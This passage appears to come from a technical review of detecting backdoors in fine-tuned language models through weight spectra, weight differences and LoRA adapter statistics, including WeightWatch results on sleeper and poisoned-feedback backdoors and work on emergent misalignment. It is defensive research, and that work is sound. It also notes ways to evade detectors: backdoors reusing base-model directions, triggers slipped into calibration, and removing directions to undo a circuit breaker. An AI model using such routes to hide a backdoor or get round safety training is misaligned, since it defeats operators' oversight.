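These outliers appear during training, and in a simple case it is possible to calculate when. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, start with a random matrix W₀ and train it to copy a fixed rank-one matrix uvᵀ. With unlimited data, a training step of size ε keeps a share 1 − ε of the current matrix and adds a share ε of the target. After t steps the matrix is

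W = (1 − ε)ᵗW₀ + [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ]uvᵀ

The noise shrinks while the learned direction grows, and an outlier appears when their ratio crosses the visibility threshold. For a square matrix whose initial noise has its edge at a singular value of 2, this happens when half of the noise is gone and half of the target is learned. With a step size of 0.01, the crossing comes at step 69. At step 68, the matrix has learned 49.5% of its target, but its largest singular value still looks like noise.

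Park and colleagues found the same kind of transition in simulations of nonlinear networks and in networks trained on real data. When two networks started from different random weights, their top singular vectors were almost unrelated before the transition but agreed after it, because training had turned both sets towards directions set by the data. With little data per input dimension, an outlier can exist only for a limited range of step sizes, because larger steps also expand the bulk, which then reabsorbs the outlier. Park and colleagues also suggest a possible origin for heavy tails, in what they call a purely schematic account, where random training noise moves the weights furthest in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

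The calculation does not depend on why the data contain the direction uvᵀ. If poisoned examples teach the network to respond to a trigger, that response would produce an outlier from the bulk of the spectrum in the same way as the response to an ordinary feature, such as a cat's ear.

### Learning without outliers

A network can also learn a good deal without producing outliers. Thamm and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with a setting that kept its weights close to their random starting values. It reached a test accuracy of 50.4%, against 55.2% for ordinary training, yet the spectrum of its second hidden layer hardly changed. When they restored that layer's initial random weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%. The layer's learned changes therefore added about eight percentage points of accuracy, but they were too small relative to the random weights to show up in the spectrum.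 In an extreme case they describe, a network learns to copy another network whose weights are random, and even a perfect copy has the spectrum of pure noise.

They recommend analysing the difference between the trained matrix and the initial one. That difference was noise plus a low-rank part that held the relevant information. This is much like subtracting a base model from its fine-tuned version, but their network had no backdoor, so the low-rank part came from ordinary learning.

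Training can change the smallest singular values. In several non-square matrices, Staats and colleagues found singular values below the lower edge of the noise, and the corresponding vectors overlapped with the main directions of the inputs. They removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from one type of matrix in Pythia and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In some feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle. Their explanation is that every singular value of a non-square random matrix starts above zero, so training can suppress a direction by lowering its singular value.

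Fine-tuning seemed to make the small singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and then deleted the smallest tenth of its singular values, accuracy dropped sharply. When they deleted them before fine-tuning, the final accuracy was about the same as with no deletion. The later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* adds that after fine-tuning the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum. The evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through small singular values is weaker, because a model that loses them beforehand could make up for the loss during fine-tuning.

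A search for large outliers in a single matrix would miss a muted direction, but a search of the weight difference would not. If fine-tuning removes a term σuvᵀ, the difference contains −σuvᵀ, which has the same singular value, σ, as if fine-tuning had added the term.

### Intruder dimensions

A defender with the base model can also check which of the fine-tuned matrix's strong directions are new. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) computes the cosine similarity between each leading singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix and every singular vector of the base matrix. A vector is called an intruder dimension if all its similarities are below a chosen limit. Although the base matrix's singular vectors span the whole space, a new vector can have low similarity to each of them if it mixes many. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 singular vectors has a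 similarity of 1/64 with each.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B models fine-tuned on mathematics or code with LoRA, at ranks up to at least 256. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them among their top ten singular vectors, and neither did a mathematics model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048. Intruders grew stronger during training, and larger training sets produced more of them, up to a point. They also caused forgetting, making the model worse at predicting text like its pretraining data. Reducing an intruder's singular value after training restored much of this ability, with little loss on the new task.

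These intruders all came from ordinary fine-tuning tasks. A defender might look for them because they are new, strong and easy to compute, but finding one does not by itself show that a model has a backdoor.

### A critical strength for each layer

Xie and Alanwar worked out how strong a LoRA adapter's change must be before an intruder appears. They studied forgetting and did not test backdoors, so anything their results suggest about backdoor detection is inference.

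Their method reuses the function D(z) of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, with the base matrix's measured singular values, heavy tail included, in the role of the noise. In the original units of the weights, a term with singular value β produces an outlier at z when D(z) = 1/β². The calculation for one layer has four steps:

1. Compute the singular values of the base matrix.
2. Evaluate D(z) at a point slightly above the largest of them.
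3. Take 1/√D(z), which is the critical strength.
4. Divide it by the largest singular value of the adapter's change.

Dividing the critical strength by the adapter's largest singular value gives the factor by which the adapter's change would have to be multiplied to create an intruder. If the critical strength is 3 and the largest singular value is 2, the factor is 1.5, so the adapter has no intruder at its normal strength. If the factor is below 1, the adapter should already have an intruder. The calculation assumes that the adapter's directions are random relative to those of the base matrix.

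The second step requires choosing how far above the largest singular value to evaluate D(z). A real matrix has a finite list of singular values, so D(z) grows without limit as z approaches the largest one, and the critical strength falls to zero. Xie and Alanwar therefore had to stay a little above it. Moving the point from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value changed the critical strength of the median layer by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in five of their base models, and 3.4 to 4.3 in the other two. These changes are well below the factor of ten at which they had decided in advance to abandon the study, but they still leave noticeable freedom, since a prediction counted as correct if it was within a factor of two.

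### How well the prediction works

To test the formula, they trained 18 adapters of ranks 16 and 256 on seven base models, using mathematics problems or general instructions. The models included a mixture-of-experts model and Mamba, which has no attention layers. For each adapted matrix, they multiplied the adapter's change by 25 factors covering a hundredfold range and recorded the first factor at which one of the top ten singular vectors had a similarity below 0.5 with every base vector. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of the recorded value in 82% of the 9,840 layer scans.

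That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because layers of the same adapter tend to have similar thresholds. Guessing the adapter's median threshold for every layer was right 83% of the time. This guess has no practical use, since it requires the scans it is meant to replace, but it shows that the thresholds were easy to predict. Taking the base matrix's largest singular value as the critical strength, a rule that Xie and Alanwar credit to Shuttleworth and colleagues, was right for 71% of layers. It ranked the layers slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.66.

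The better evidence is how well the formula identified layers with intruders at the adapter's normal strength. Fourteen adapters had layers both with and without intruders, and the formula told them apart with an average AUC of 0.89. This AUC does not measure how well the formula distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones.

Many of the errors came from base matrices with isolated outliers, as in OLMo-2. Xie and Alanwar also calculated a critical strength that ignored such outliers, and the geometric mean of the two values was within a factor of two for 98% of layers. They chose this combination after seeing their own results, but it is probably a real improvement because it then reached 99.7% on six adapters that other people had made and that played no part in the choice.

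Trained adapters usually produced intruders at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the formula predicted. Most of this gap disappeared when Xie and Alanwar measured the position of the adapter's directions relative to the base matrix and allowed any direction, not just the strongest, to cross first.

Forgetting began near the same thresholds. Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by half had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median measured threshold. In Mistral, strengthening the adapter only in layers predicted to be above their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while adding the same energy to the other layers raised it to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the contrast was only about 1.5 to 1. Capping each layer's strength with the formula reduced forgetting in Mistral by 62%, but a uniform cap with the same average did about as well,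 and halving the learning rate did better.

### Concentrated, diffuse and aligned updates

Trained adapters differ in many ways at once, so Xie and Alanwar also built artificial ones for about 24 matrices of Qwen. The artificial adapters for a given matrix all had the same total energy, enough to give a single direction twice the critical strength if concentrated in it.

| Directions in the update | Position relative to the base matrix | Result |
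|---|---|---|
| One | Random | Intruder in every matrix at half of full strength, as predicted |
| Sixteen | Random | Intruders at about three times that strength |
| One | Aligned with the strongest directions | No intruder at any strength |
| Several | Aligned with the strongest directions | No intruder at any strength |
| One | Aligned with directions in the bulk | New outlier at half of full strength, but never an intruder |

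The second row agrees with the earlier calculations on spreading energy. Splitting the energy equally among sixteen directions gives each a quarter of the original singular value, so intruders should appear at four times the strength. They appeared at three times the strength because only one of the sixteen directions needs to cross the threshold.

The last row shows that an outlier is not always an intruder. The update pushed a singular value out of the bulk, but its singular vector still resembled one in the base model. A search for unfamiliar directions would therefore miss this change, although a search for new outliers would find it. A backdoor that reused the base model's directions could presumably also escape an intruder test, even if the backdoor were strong.

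Full fine-tuning resembled an extreme version of the diffuse case. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for the same number of steps as the adapters. The changes were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, by a measure that counts how many directions share the energy. Outside the base model's leading directions, the strongest part of the change was typically 1/200 to 1/100 of the critical strength. Only 0.5% of Qwen's matrices and none of Llama's had an intruder.

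Xie and Alanwar attribute this contrast with LoRA to diffusion, but diffusion can explain only part of it. In the median layer, Llama's rank-256 mathematics adapter was within a factor of about three of the critical strength. Spreading its energy over 345 directions would weaken the strongest direction by a factor of at most 19, leaving it around 50 times below the critical strength. The measured figure for Llama was about 125 times below. The rest of the difference must come from a smaller total change or from overlap with directions that the base model already used strongly.

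### Intruders in harmless adapters

Under one training recipe, the share of layers with intruders varied enormously between base models. At rank 256, it was 0% in OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% in Qwen and Llama, 45% in Mamba and 91% in Mistral. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered just as much. For Mistral at rank 256 on mathematics problems, the shares were:

| Learning rate | 0.000025 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
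|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers with an intruder | 0% | 3% | 27% | 91% | 93% | 100% |

The task had a smaller effect. When trained on other tasks instead of mathematics, Mistral had intruders in 79% of layers for code, 68% for chat and 61% for summaries.

A detector that only counted intruders would therefore respond mainly to the base model and the training settings. It would flag an ordinary Mistral adapter in nearly every layer, but might pass a backdoored OLMo-2 adapter trained with the same recipe because it had no intruders. To use the count, a defender would need clean adapters for the same base model with similar ranks and learning rates, and publishers do not always disclose these settings.

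The intruder test detects almost nothing in a fully fine-tuned model. A change 100 times below the critical strength doesn't stand out from the base model's own singular values, whether it adds a backdoor or harmless knowledge. Subtracting the base model's weights first avoids this problem.

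## Experiments that compare a fine-tuned model with its base

Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's removes the features the base had already learned, so the strongest directions that remain should come from fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions in a monitor called WeightWatch, which runs alongside a fine-tuned model and flags any input that pushes the model's activations unusually far along one of them.

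### How WeightWatch works

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for every token. Two matrices per layer do this writing, one at the end of the attention block and one at the end of the feed-forward block. WeightWatch uses only these two:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one.
2. Take the 20 strongest left singular vectors of the difference. These are the output directions that fine-tuning changed most.
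3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls more than 0.01 outside the recorded range for any direction.

WeightWatch keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's own, and it skips the last three layers for numerical stability. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, that leaves 29 layers with 40 directions each, or 1,160 in total.

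Zhong and Raghunathan give a reason to expect a few directions in the weight change to matter. If gradient descent trains a matrix on a single input v, every step adds a term of the form uvᵀ, where only u varies between steps, so the total change has rank one regardless of the number of steps. Real training data contains many inputs, but a trigger repeated across the poisoned examples presumably gives their inputs a shared component.

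### How many false alarms to expect

If n − 1 clean inputs set the range for one direction and the next input comes from the same distribution, each of the n inputs is equally likely to have the highest value. The new input therefore exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/n, and it falls below the old minimum with the same probability. The chance of a false alarm is 2/n for one direction and at most 2t/n for t directions.

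Zhong and Raghunathan collected 50,000 conversations and used 45,000 of them to set the ranges. With 1,160 directions, the bound on the alarm rate is 2,320/45,000, or 5.2%, and keeping two ranges per direction doubles it to 10.3%. The average rates they measured were much lower, from 0.20% to 0.70%. The 0.01 margin probably explains part of the gap. A strange input may also fall outside several ranges at once, and the bound counts each of these as a separate alarm.

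The bound would also hold for 1,160 random directions, so it isn't evidence that WeightWatch finds backdoors. The bound also assumes that new inputs resemble the old ones. A service that suddenly gained many users writing in a new language could see more false alarms than the bound allows.

### Nine kinds of backdoor

The main experiments used versions of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan took five LoRA models from BackdoorLLM, a public collection, and five models from a competition in which the organisers poisoned the human feedback used for reinforcement learning. They trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves, using three sets of trigger words per type and saving five checkpoints from each run.

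| Training method | Trigger | Models | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 1 | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | Sleeper: "Current year: 2024" | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 1 | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% |
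| Full fine-tuning | One word | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 15 | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned feedback | One phrase | 5 | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as 93% to 100% of triggered completions flagged across all nine setups, but the third row shows 66.67%. They suspect that two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were so common in the calibration conversations that the normal ranges already included the model's response to them. To check, they trained a new adapter with three unusual trigger words. The share flagged before the reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by its end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words can therefore explain only part of the shortfall. The new adapter was also somewhat incoherent,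 which makes the comparison less reliable.

Detection seems to depend heavily on the quality of the backdoored model. An earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, trained on BackdoorLLM's small and uneven dataset, often produced incoherent text. In these models, WeightWatch flagged only 56% of completions when the trigger was two words together, and 73% when it was either of two words. The figures in the table come from new models trained on better data. In the either-word row, WeightWatch missed triggered prompts only at checkpoints saved after 100 or 200 steps, before the backdoor matured at around step 250, and flagged every triggered prompt from step 300 onwards.

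The sleeper result depends on one adapter triggered by a fixed phrase. Zhong and Raghunathan did not include a fully fine-tuned version because their first attempt responded to "2024" alone, a string common in ordinary conversations. They did not test a model that works out the date from context.

### Comparison with BEAT

BEAT, an earlier detector, needs only to query the model. It attaches the suspicious input to a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, as it would if the input contained a trigger. On the five models with poisoned feedback, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%. WeightWatch caught between 98.7% and 100% at a false positive rate below 2%. At a false positive rate of 10%, BEAT caught between 2% and 98%, depending on the model.

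The comparison between the two methods was unequal. WeightWatch had access to the weights of both models, while BEAT had access to neither set. BEAT's developers had also measured false positives on 100 short chat prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan used a mix that included jailbreak attempts and instructions such as a request to summarise the passage above. Adding that request to a harmful text also stops the refusal, because the model writes a harmless summary instead.

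A fairer baseline also used both models. It measured how far an input's activations moved between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and flagged large movements. At about 2% false positives on ordinary prompts, it caught 97% of triggered prompts in one model but only 12% in another. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Poisoned feedback had taught these models to refuse harmful requests as well as to obey the trigger, and looking at one direction at a time can separate these two changes, while a single total cannot.

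### Weaker directions and missing base models

A backdoor's direction can be weaker than others in the same matrix. In a case study of one poisoned-feedback model, Zhong and Raghunathan compared 313 harmful prompts, 313 similar harmless ones, and the harmful prompts with the trigger added. A single direction, the twelfth strongest in its matrix, cleanly separated the triggered prompts from all the others. A defender who checked only the largest singular value would have missed it.

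WeightWatch monitors twenty directions per matrix and uses the inputs to identify which ones matter, so it can succeed where a search for one pronounced outlier would fail. The number twenty was chosen from experience, and a more complex update might require more directions.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model. They used the five poisoned-feedback models again, with ranges narrow enough to give about 10% false positives:

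| Model | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 45.1% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 43.1% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |

In the first model, triggered prompts set off fewer alarms than ordinary conversations did. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the model's random starting weights is the cause. The backdoor could also rank below the top twenty directions because a base model learns many strong directions in pretraining. A defender without the base model could not have known which of these five results to expect.

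### Catching a trigger and clearing a model

WeightWatch can catch a trigger when someone uses it, but it does not certify an unused model as clean. It takes the top twenty directions from every matrix without testing whether their singular values are larger than noise would produce, so even a harmless fine-tune of Llama 2 7B gets 1,160 monitored directions. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the method has nothing to flag if no trigger appears in the traffic.

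That still helps a company running the model, because it can block an attack on its first use, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to download the model. The operator also has to protect the recorded ranges. A trigger that appears during calibration counts as normal afterward. The published algorithm also widens a range after each flag, so a second use of the same trigger might pass unless the operator leaves flagged inputs out of the ranges.

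Harmless or even protective training can also produce such directions. WeightWatch flagged 86% of questions about Harry Potter in a model that researchers had trained to forget the books. In three ordinary instruction-tuned models, it found directions for refusals, step-by-step answers and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Qwen 2.5 had unusually many emoji directions. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on 50 prompts where emoji would suit, and it used them in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama 3.1. The test confirmed a real effect of training, though not a backdoor. The absence of a direction is also weak evidence that a topic was absent from training. About 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled were political, yet none of OLMo's directions had a political label.

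One model was trained with a circuit breaker, which disrupts its internal state when it starts to write something harmful. Starting its reply with an agreeable phrase produced harmful answers in 0% of tests, but also removing the flagged directions from its activations raised this to 82%. This supports the claim that leading singular vectors can carry a learned behaviour, and it gives attackers a way to undo safety training.

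### Reading the difference without the trigger

An auditor who cannot wait for the trigger could try to translate the directions into words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* does this with backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. A direction in the middle of a network affects the output only through the remaining layers, so the method multiplies it by a matrix that estimates their average effect, then ranks the vocabulary by the result. In 11 of 12 settings, a token naming the backdoor's behaviour was in the top ten. But the experimenters had chosen the target word in advance, and an auditor would have to recognise it among many lists of unrelated tokens.

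Each backdoored model had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Comparison with the controls showed that two apparent successes reflected fine-tuning alone. One was a set of refusal words in a LoRA model. The other came from a related method that looks for the trigger by ranking the tokens that the fine-tuned matrices respond to. The trigger ranked just as high in the control, so its rank reflected its presence in the training data, whether or not it activated a backdoor.

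*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks only for the trigger. Its calibrated ranking put one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Without calibration, the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Identifying the trigger did not locate the weights responsible for the backdoor, since the trigger still worked 97% of the time after the experimenter restored every scanned weight to its base value.

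### Why beating noise only shows that training happened

Gupta warns that comparing a suspect model with its base can certify only that someone fine-tuned it, because any fine-tuning changes the spectrum. Any outlier in the weight difference would be suspicious if the difference for a clean model looked like noise.

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) compared 13 pairs of officially released models of up to 8 billion parameters. The pairs included base models and their chat versions, successive stages of post-training, and specialists in mathematics or code. In every pair, the weight-difference matrices had, on average, many singular values above the largest one expected from a noise matrix with the same shape and energy, so a pure-noise test would flag all 13 pairs. The average number of these singular values per matrix ranged from 22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B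 to 243 in Qwen3-8B.

The difference between two models' weights does not look like noise even when the models are unrelated. One released fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B did not descend from the main version of its published base, and the cosine between their weights was 0.00. Altaf summarised each difference by its stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, given here as a share of the largest possible rank. It was 0.077 for the unrelated pair, 0.080 for the fine-tune and its true parent, and 0.336 for noise. The spectrum therefore did not reveal that the base was wrong. Checking the cosine first takes little compute and helps avoid this mistake.

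Rounding is another source of structure to rule out. Publishers usually store weights with about eight significant binary digits, and rounding to that precision can erase small updates and add errors. In OLMo's reinforcement-learning stage, 52% of the entries in the weight difference were exactly zero, and only 3% of its directions were stronger than rounding could produce.

### The matched comparison

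If almost every fine-tune beats noise, a spectral test for harm needs harmful changes to be more concentrated than harmless ones. Gupta proposes an experiment to find out, but does not run it. It requires three models:

- a base model;
- a harmless control, fine-tuned from that base on neutral data;
- a misaligned model, fine-tuned from the same base with the same recipe, except that the data install a harmful objective.

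For each layer, the experimenter subtracts the base model's weights from those of the two fine-tuned models, one misaligned and one a control, and counts the outliers in each difference. Gupta predicts that only the misaligned model's update will fall below the critical rank and produce an outlier. The test fails if the control's update is equally concentrated.

Equal energy matters because a larger update can look suspicious just because of its size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of update size perfectly separated its backdoored adapters from its clean ones, though that result could be specific to its training setup. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* found that differences in size caused false alarms. Rescaling all updates to a common size reduced the number of clean models flagged from two of six to none, and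 the test still detected every backdoor.

Gupta's procedure also rescales the two weight differences to the same energy, but this cannot affect the outlier test, because multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its top singular value and its estimated noise level by the same factor. The two differences have to be matched during training instead. Altaf found that training Qwen2.5-0.5B on code for about 1,800 steps instead of 700 raised the stable rank of the update from 0.094 to 0.114, a change that later rescaling would not undo.

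The experiment also needs full fine-tuning rather than a low-rank adapter. An adapter's rank is set in advance, which would hide any natural difference in rank between the updates the two objectives produce, and its update has no bulk of noisy singular values for an outlier to stand out from.

### Emergent misalignment from a rank-one adapter

The main reason to expect harmful updates to be concentrated comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it by training models to write insecure code. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Turner and colleagues then produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and showed that low-rank adapters were enough to cause it. Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in the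 activations of separately trained models, and used a direction from one model to suppress the misbehaviour in another.

A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix along a single direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines how robust emergent misalignment is by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice through a single such adapter, with its output multiplied by 256. If a change to one direction can cause broad misbehaviour, a harmful update could in principle have the lowest possible rank.

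But the experimenter chose the rank, so the result shows that one direction is sufficient, not that training would use only one if it could change every weight. In that case, most of the energy of the weight change might go into directions that have little to do with the misbehaviour.

A single direction in the activations does not imply a single direction in the weights. Gupta cites a cosine similarity of about 0.04 between the direction that a rank-one adapter writes and the activation direction that controls the misbehaviour. Removing the activation direction eliminated most of the misbehaviour, but a defender reading the adapter's weights would have found a nearly perpendicular direction.

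*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a similar gap during training. Removing a small set of directions linked to the model's persona from its activations throughout fine-tuning resulted in no misaligned answers, although the model also largely failed to learn the narrow task. Preventing two sets of weight matrices from changing along the same directions resulted in 26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The model could evidently reach the same behaviour through other changes to its weights.

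### How concentrated harmless training is

Useful skills can be just as compact. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) took models trained by reinforcement learning to reason better, kept only the strongest direction of each weight difference, scaled it up to the original energy, and added it to the base model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes the resulting model as reasoning nearly as well as the fully trained one. This closely parallels the rank-one adapter, but the outcome is benign.

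Narrow training may be enough to concentrate a weight update in a small share of the possible directions. *Behemoth* (2026) fully fine-tuned a small model to change a single harmless fact, and fewer than 40 of 256 directions captured 95% of the change in a layer. Training a model to have a backdoor is also narrow, so it might produce a concentrated update for the same reason.

Altaf's own training runs provide the most direct measurement of the benign side. They used two small models, full fine-tuning and nearly equal numbers of training tokens for the first four kinds of data below. The preference runs continued from the instruction-tuned Qwen model. The figures are the average share of an update's energy in its strongest direction:

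| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Wikipedia | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Python code | 3.8% | 5.5% |
| Wikipedia with the words scrambled | 9.0% | 21.0% |
| Human preferences | 5.8% | – |
| Preferences, half of them reversed | 5.7% | – |
| Pure noise, for comparison | 0.6% | 0.5% |

These updates also have a long tail of weak directions, so full fine-tuning looks diffuse by other measures. An outlier test responds to the strongest directions. In Qwen's square query matrices, the top direction of the instruction-tuned update had about eight times the share of energy expected from noise. By the outlier formula, that corresponds to a planted direction with θ of roughly 30, compared with a visibility threshold of 1.

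This contradicts Gupta's prediction that a harmless control would show no outlier, at least for the models Altaf measured. A weaker version could still be true if harmful updates were even more concentrated than harmless ones. But the models trained on scrambled text, which contains almost nothing to learn beyond word frequencies, had the most concentrated updates of all, for reasons Altaf could not explain. A detector tuned to concentration would rank those models as the most suspicious, so the weaker version would be harder to use as a test.

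The directions seem more informative than the shape of the spectrum. In SmolLM2, the top 16 directions from two runs on the same kind of data had an average overlap of 0.34 to 0.51, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for different kinds of data. Gupta suggests a similar comparison of leading directions as a second test. But such a comparison can miss large changes in the training data. Two runs on real preferences overlapped by 0.28, and one of them overlapped by 0.27 with the run whose preferences were half reversed. Reversing a preference can flip an update's sign without changing its directions, so a comparison that ignores signs cannot detect the reversal.

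Altaf trained no harmful or backdoored models, so these results cover only the benign half of the comparison. Well-matched pairs now exist for emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all of its harmful datasets with a control that has the same prompts, domain and format but different answers. Across 104 control adapters, the average change in misaligned behaviour was close to zero. However, one control, a Ministral model trained to write secure code, became noticeably misaligned, so experimenters would have to test each control's behaviour before using it as a baseline. All the controls are adapters, so Gupta's comparison would require retraining the same pairs with all weights trainable.

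## Experiments on LoRA adapters

The noise threshold does not work on an adapter examined alone, because a low-rank matrix has no bulk of small singular values to compare outliers against. At rank 16, the change to a matrix has at most 16 nonzero singular values. A noise level estimated from the median singular value would therefore be zero, and the test would flag every adapter, harmless or not. Adding the adapter to its base model and looking for intruder dimensions does not solve the problem, because intruder dimensions depend mostly on the base model and the learning rate. Adapter detectors instead compare an adapter with others known to be clean or backdoored.

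The sixteen singular values take little compute to find. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) writes the two thin matrices as B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q have length one and are at right angles to each other. The change is then BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ. The Q's don't affect the non-zero singular values, so the defender only has to decompose R₁R₂ᵀ, which is 16 by 16.

### Five statistics from one layer

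Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built a detector that looks only at layer 21. For each of the layer's four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), it computes five statistics of the adapter's change:

| Statistic | Definition | Expected in a poisoned adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Top singular value | σ₁ | Higher |
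| Norm | Square root of Σσᵢ² | Higher |
| Concentration | σ₁/Σσᵢ | Higher |
| Entropy | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | Lower |
| Kurtosis | How heavy the tails of the matrix's entries are | Higher |

The top singular value and the norm measure the size of the change, while the other three measure its shape and stay the same if every entry doubles. An adapter with sixteen equal singular values has a concentration of 0.06 and an entropy of 2.77. If one value makes up half the total and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the concentration rises to 0.5 and the entropy falls to 2.05. The expectations in the table are based on the idea that a backdoor is a simple mapping from trigger to response and should therefore dominate the update.

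The detector standardises the resulting twenty numbers and combines them by logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated the detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each. The benign adapters were trained on data from eight public datasets, which included general instructions, school mathematics and programming. The poisoned adapters were trained to output "HACKED" in response to a trigger, either a rare token or a particular phrase, and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The detector classified every test adapter correctly in all three families.

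In this benchmark, the top singular value and the norm, which measure the size of an update, were the weakest statistics when tested separately. Concentration, entropy and kurtosis, which describe its shape, did better, though the best one varied between families.

An earlier version of the paper used only Llama and added the four matrices together before computing the statistics. Its detector wrongly flagged one of 50 benign adapters and missed two of 50 poisoned ones. That version also includes a worked example with values that no matrix could have: a top singular value of 8.5, a norm of 12.3 and a concentration of 0.92. The sum of the singular values is never smaller than the norm, so the concentration could be at most 8.5/12.3, or 0.69. The mistake doesn't invalidate the test results, but it strengthens the case for rerunning the tests independently.

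### Layer, rank and model family

To see how much layer and rank mattered, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined four measures of the difference between clean and poisoned adapters into a score from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. At layer 21, it was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. They had argued in the earlier version that a rank above 16 would let the backdoor blend into the rest of the update, but the score hardly fell between ranks 16 and 32.

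Each adapter in this comparison seems to have changed only one layer. The adapters in the main benchmark may have been built the same way, since the earlier version describes them all as targeting layer 21. If so, the backdoor had to be in the matrices that the detector examines. An adapter on a public hub often changes every layer, so its backdoor could be in any of them.

The top singular direction sometimes revealed the attacker's output. In Llama, the researchers listed the twenty tokens closest to this direction of the output matrix and looked for a piece of "HACKED". The first such piece was at position 4.75 on average with 5% poison, 9.59 with 3%, and 20.35 with 1%. They recorded position 21 when no piece was on the list. The detector could therefore catch weak backdoors that a person reading the tokens would nearly always miss.

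Across 2,104 adapters, the five statistics depended more on the base model than on the backdoor. The average cosine similarity between adapters' statistics was 0.322 within a model family and −0.154 between families. Poisoning shifted the statistics within each family, but the poisoned adapters did not all fall in one region. A defender would therefore need a new set of labelled adapters for every family.

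### A study where size worked and concentration failed

Travis Lelle got nearly the opposite result in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. The adapters made Qwen2.5-1.5B classify prompts as benign or as attempts to hijack a language model. With a poisoned adapter, the model answered "BENIGN" to any prompt that started with a certain technical citation. For each of an adapter's 196 matrices, Lelle computed the norm of the change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and several measures of spectral shape.

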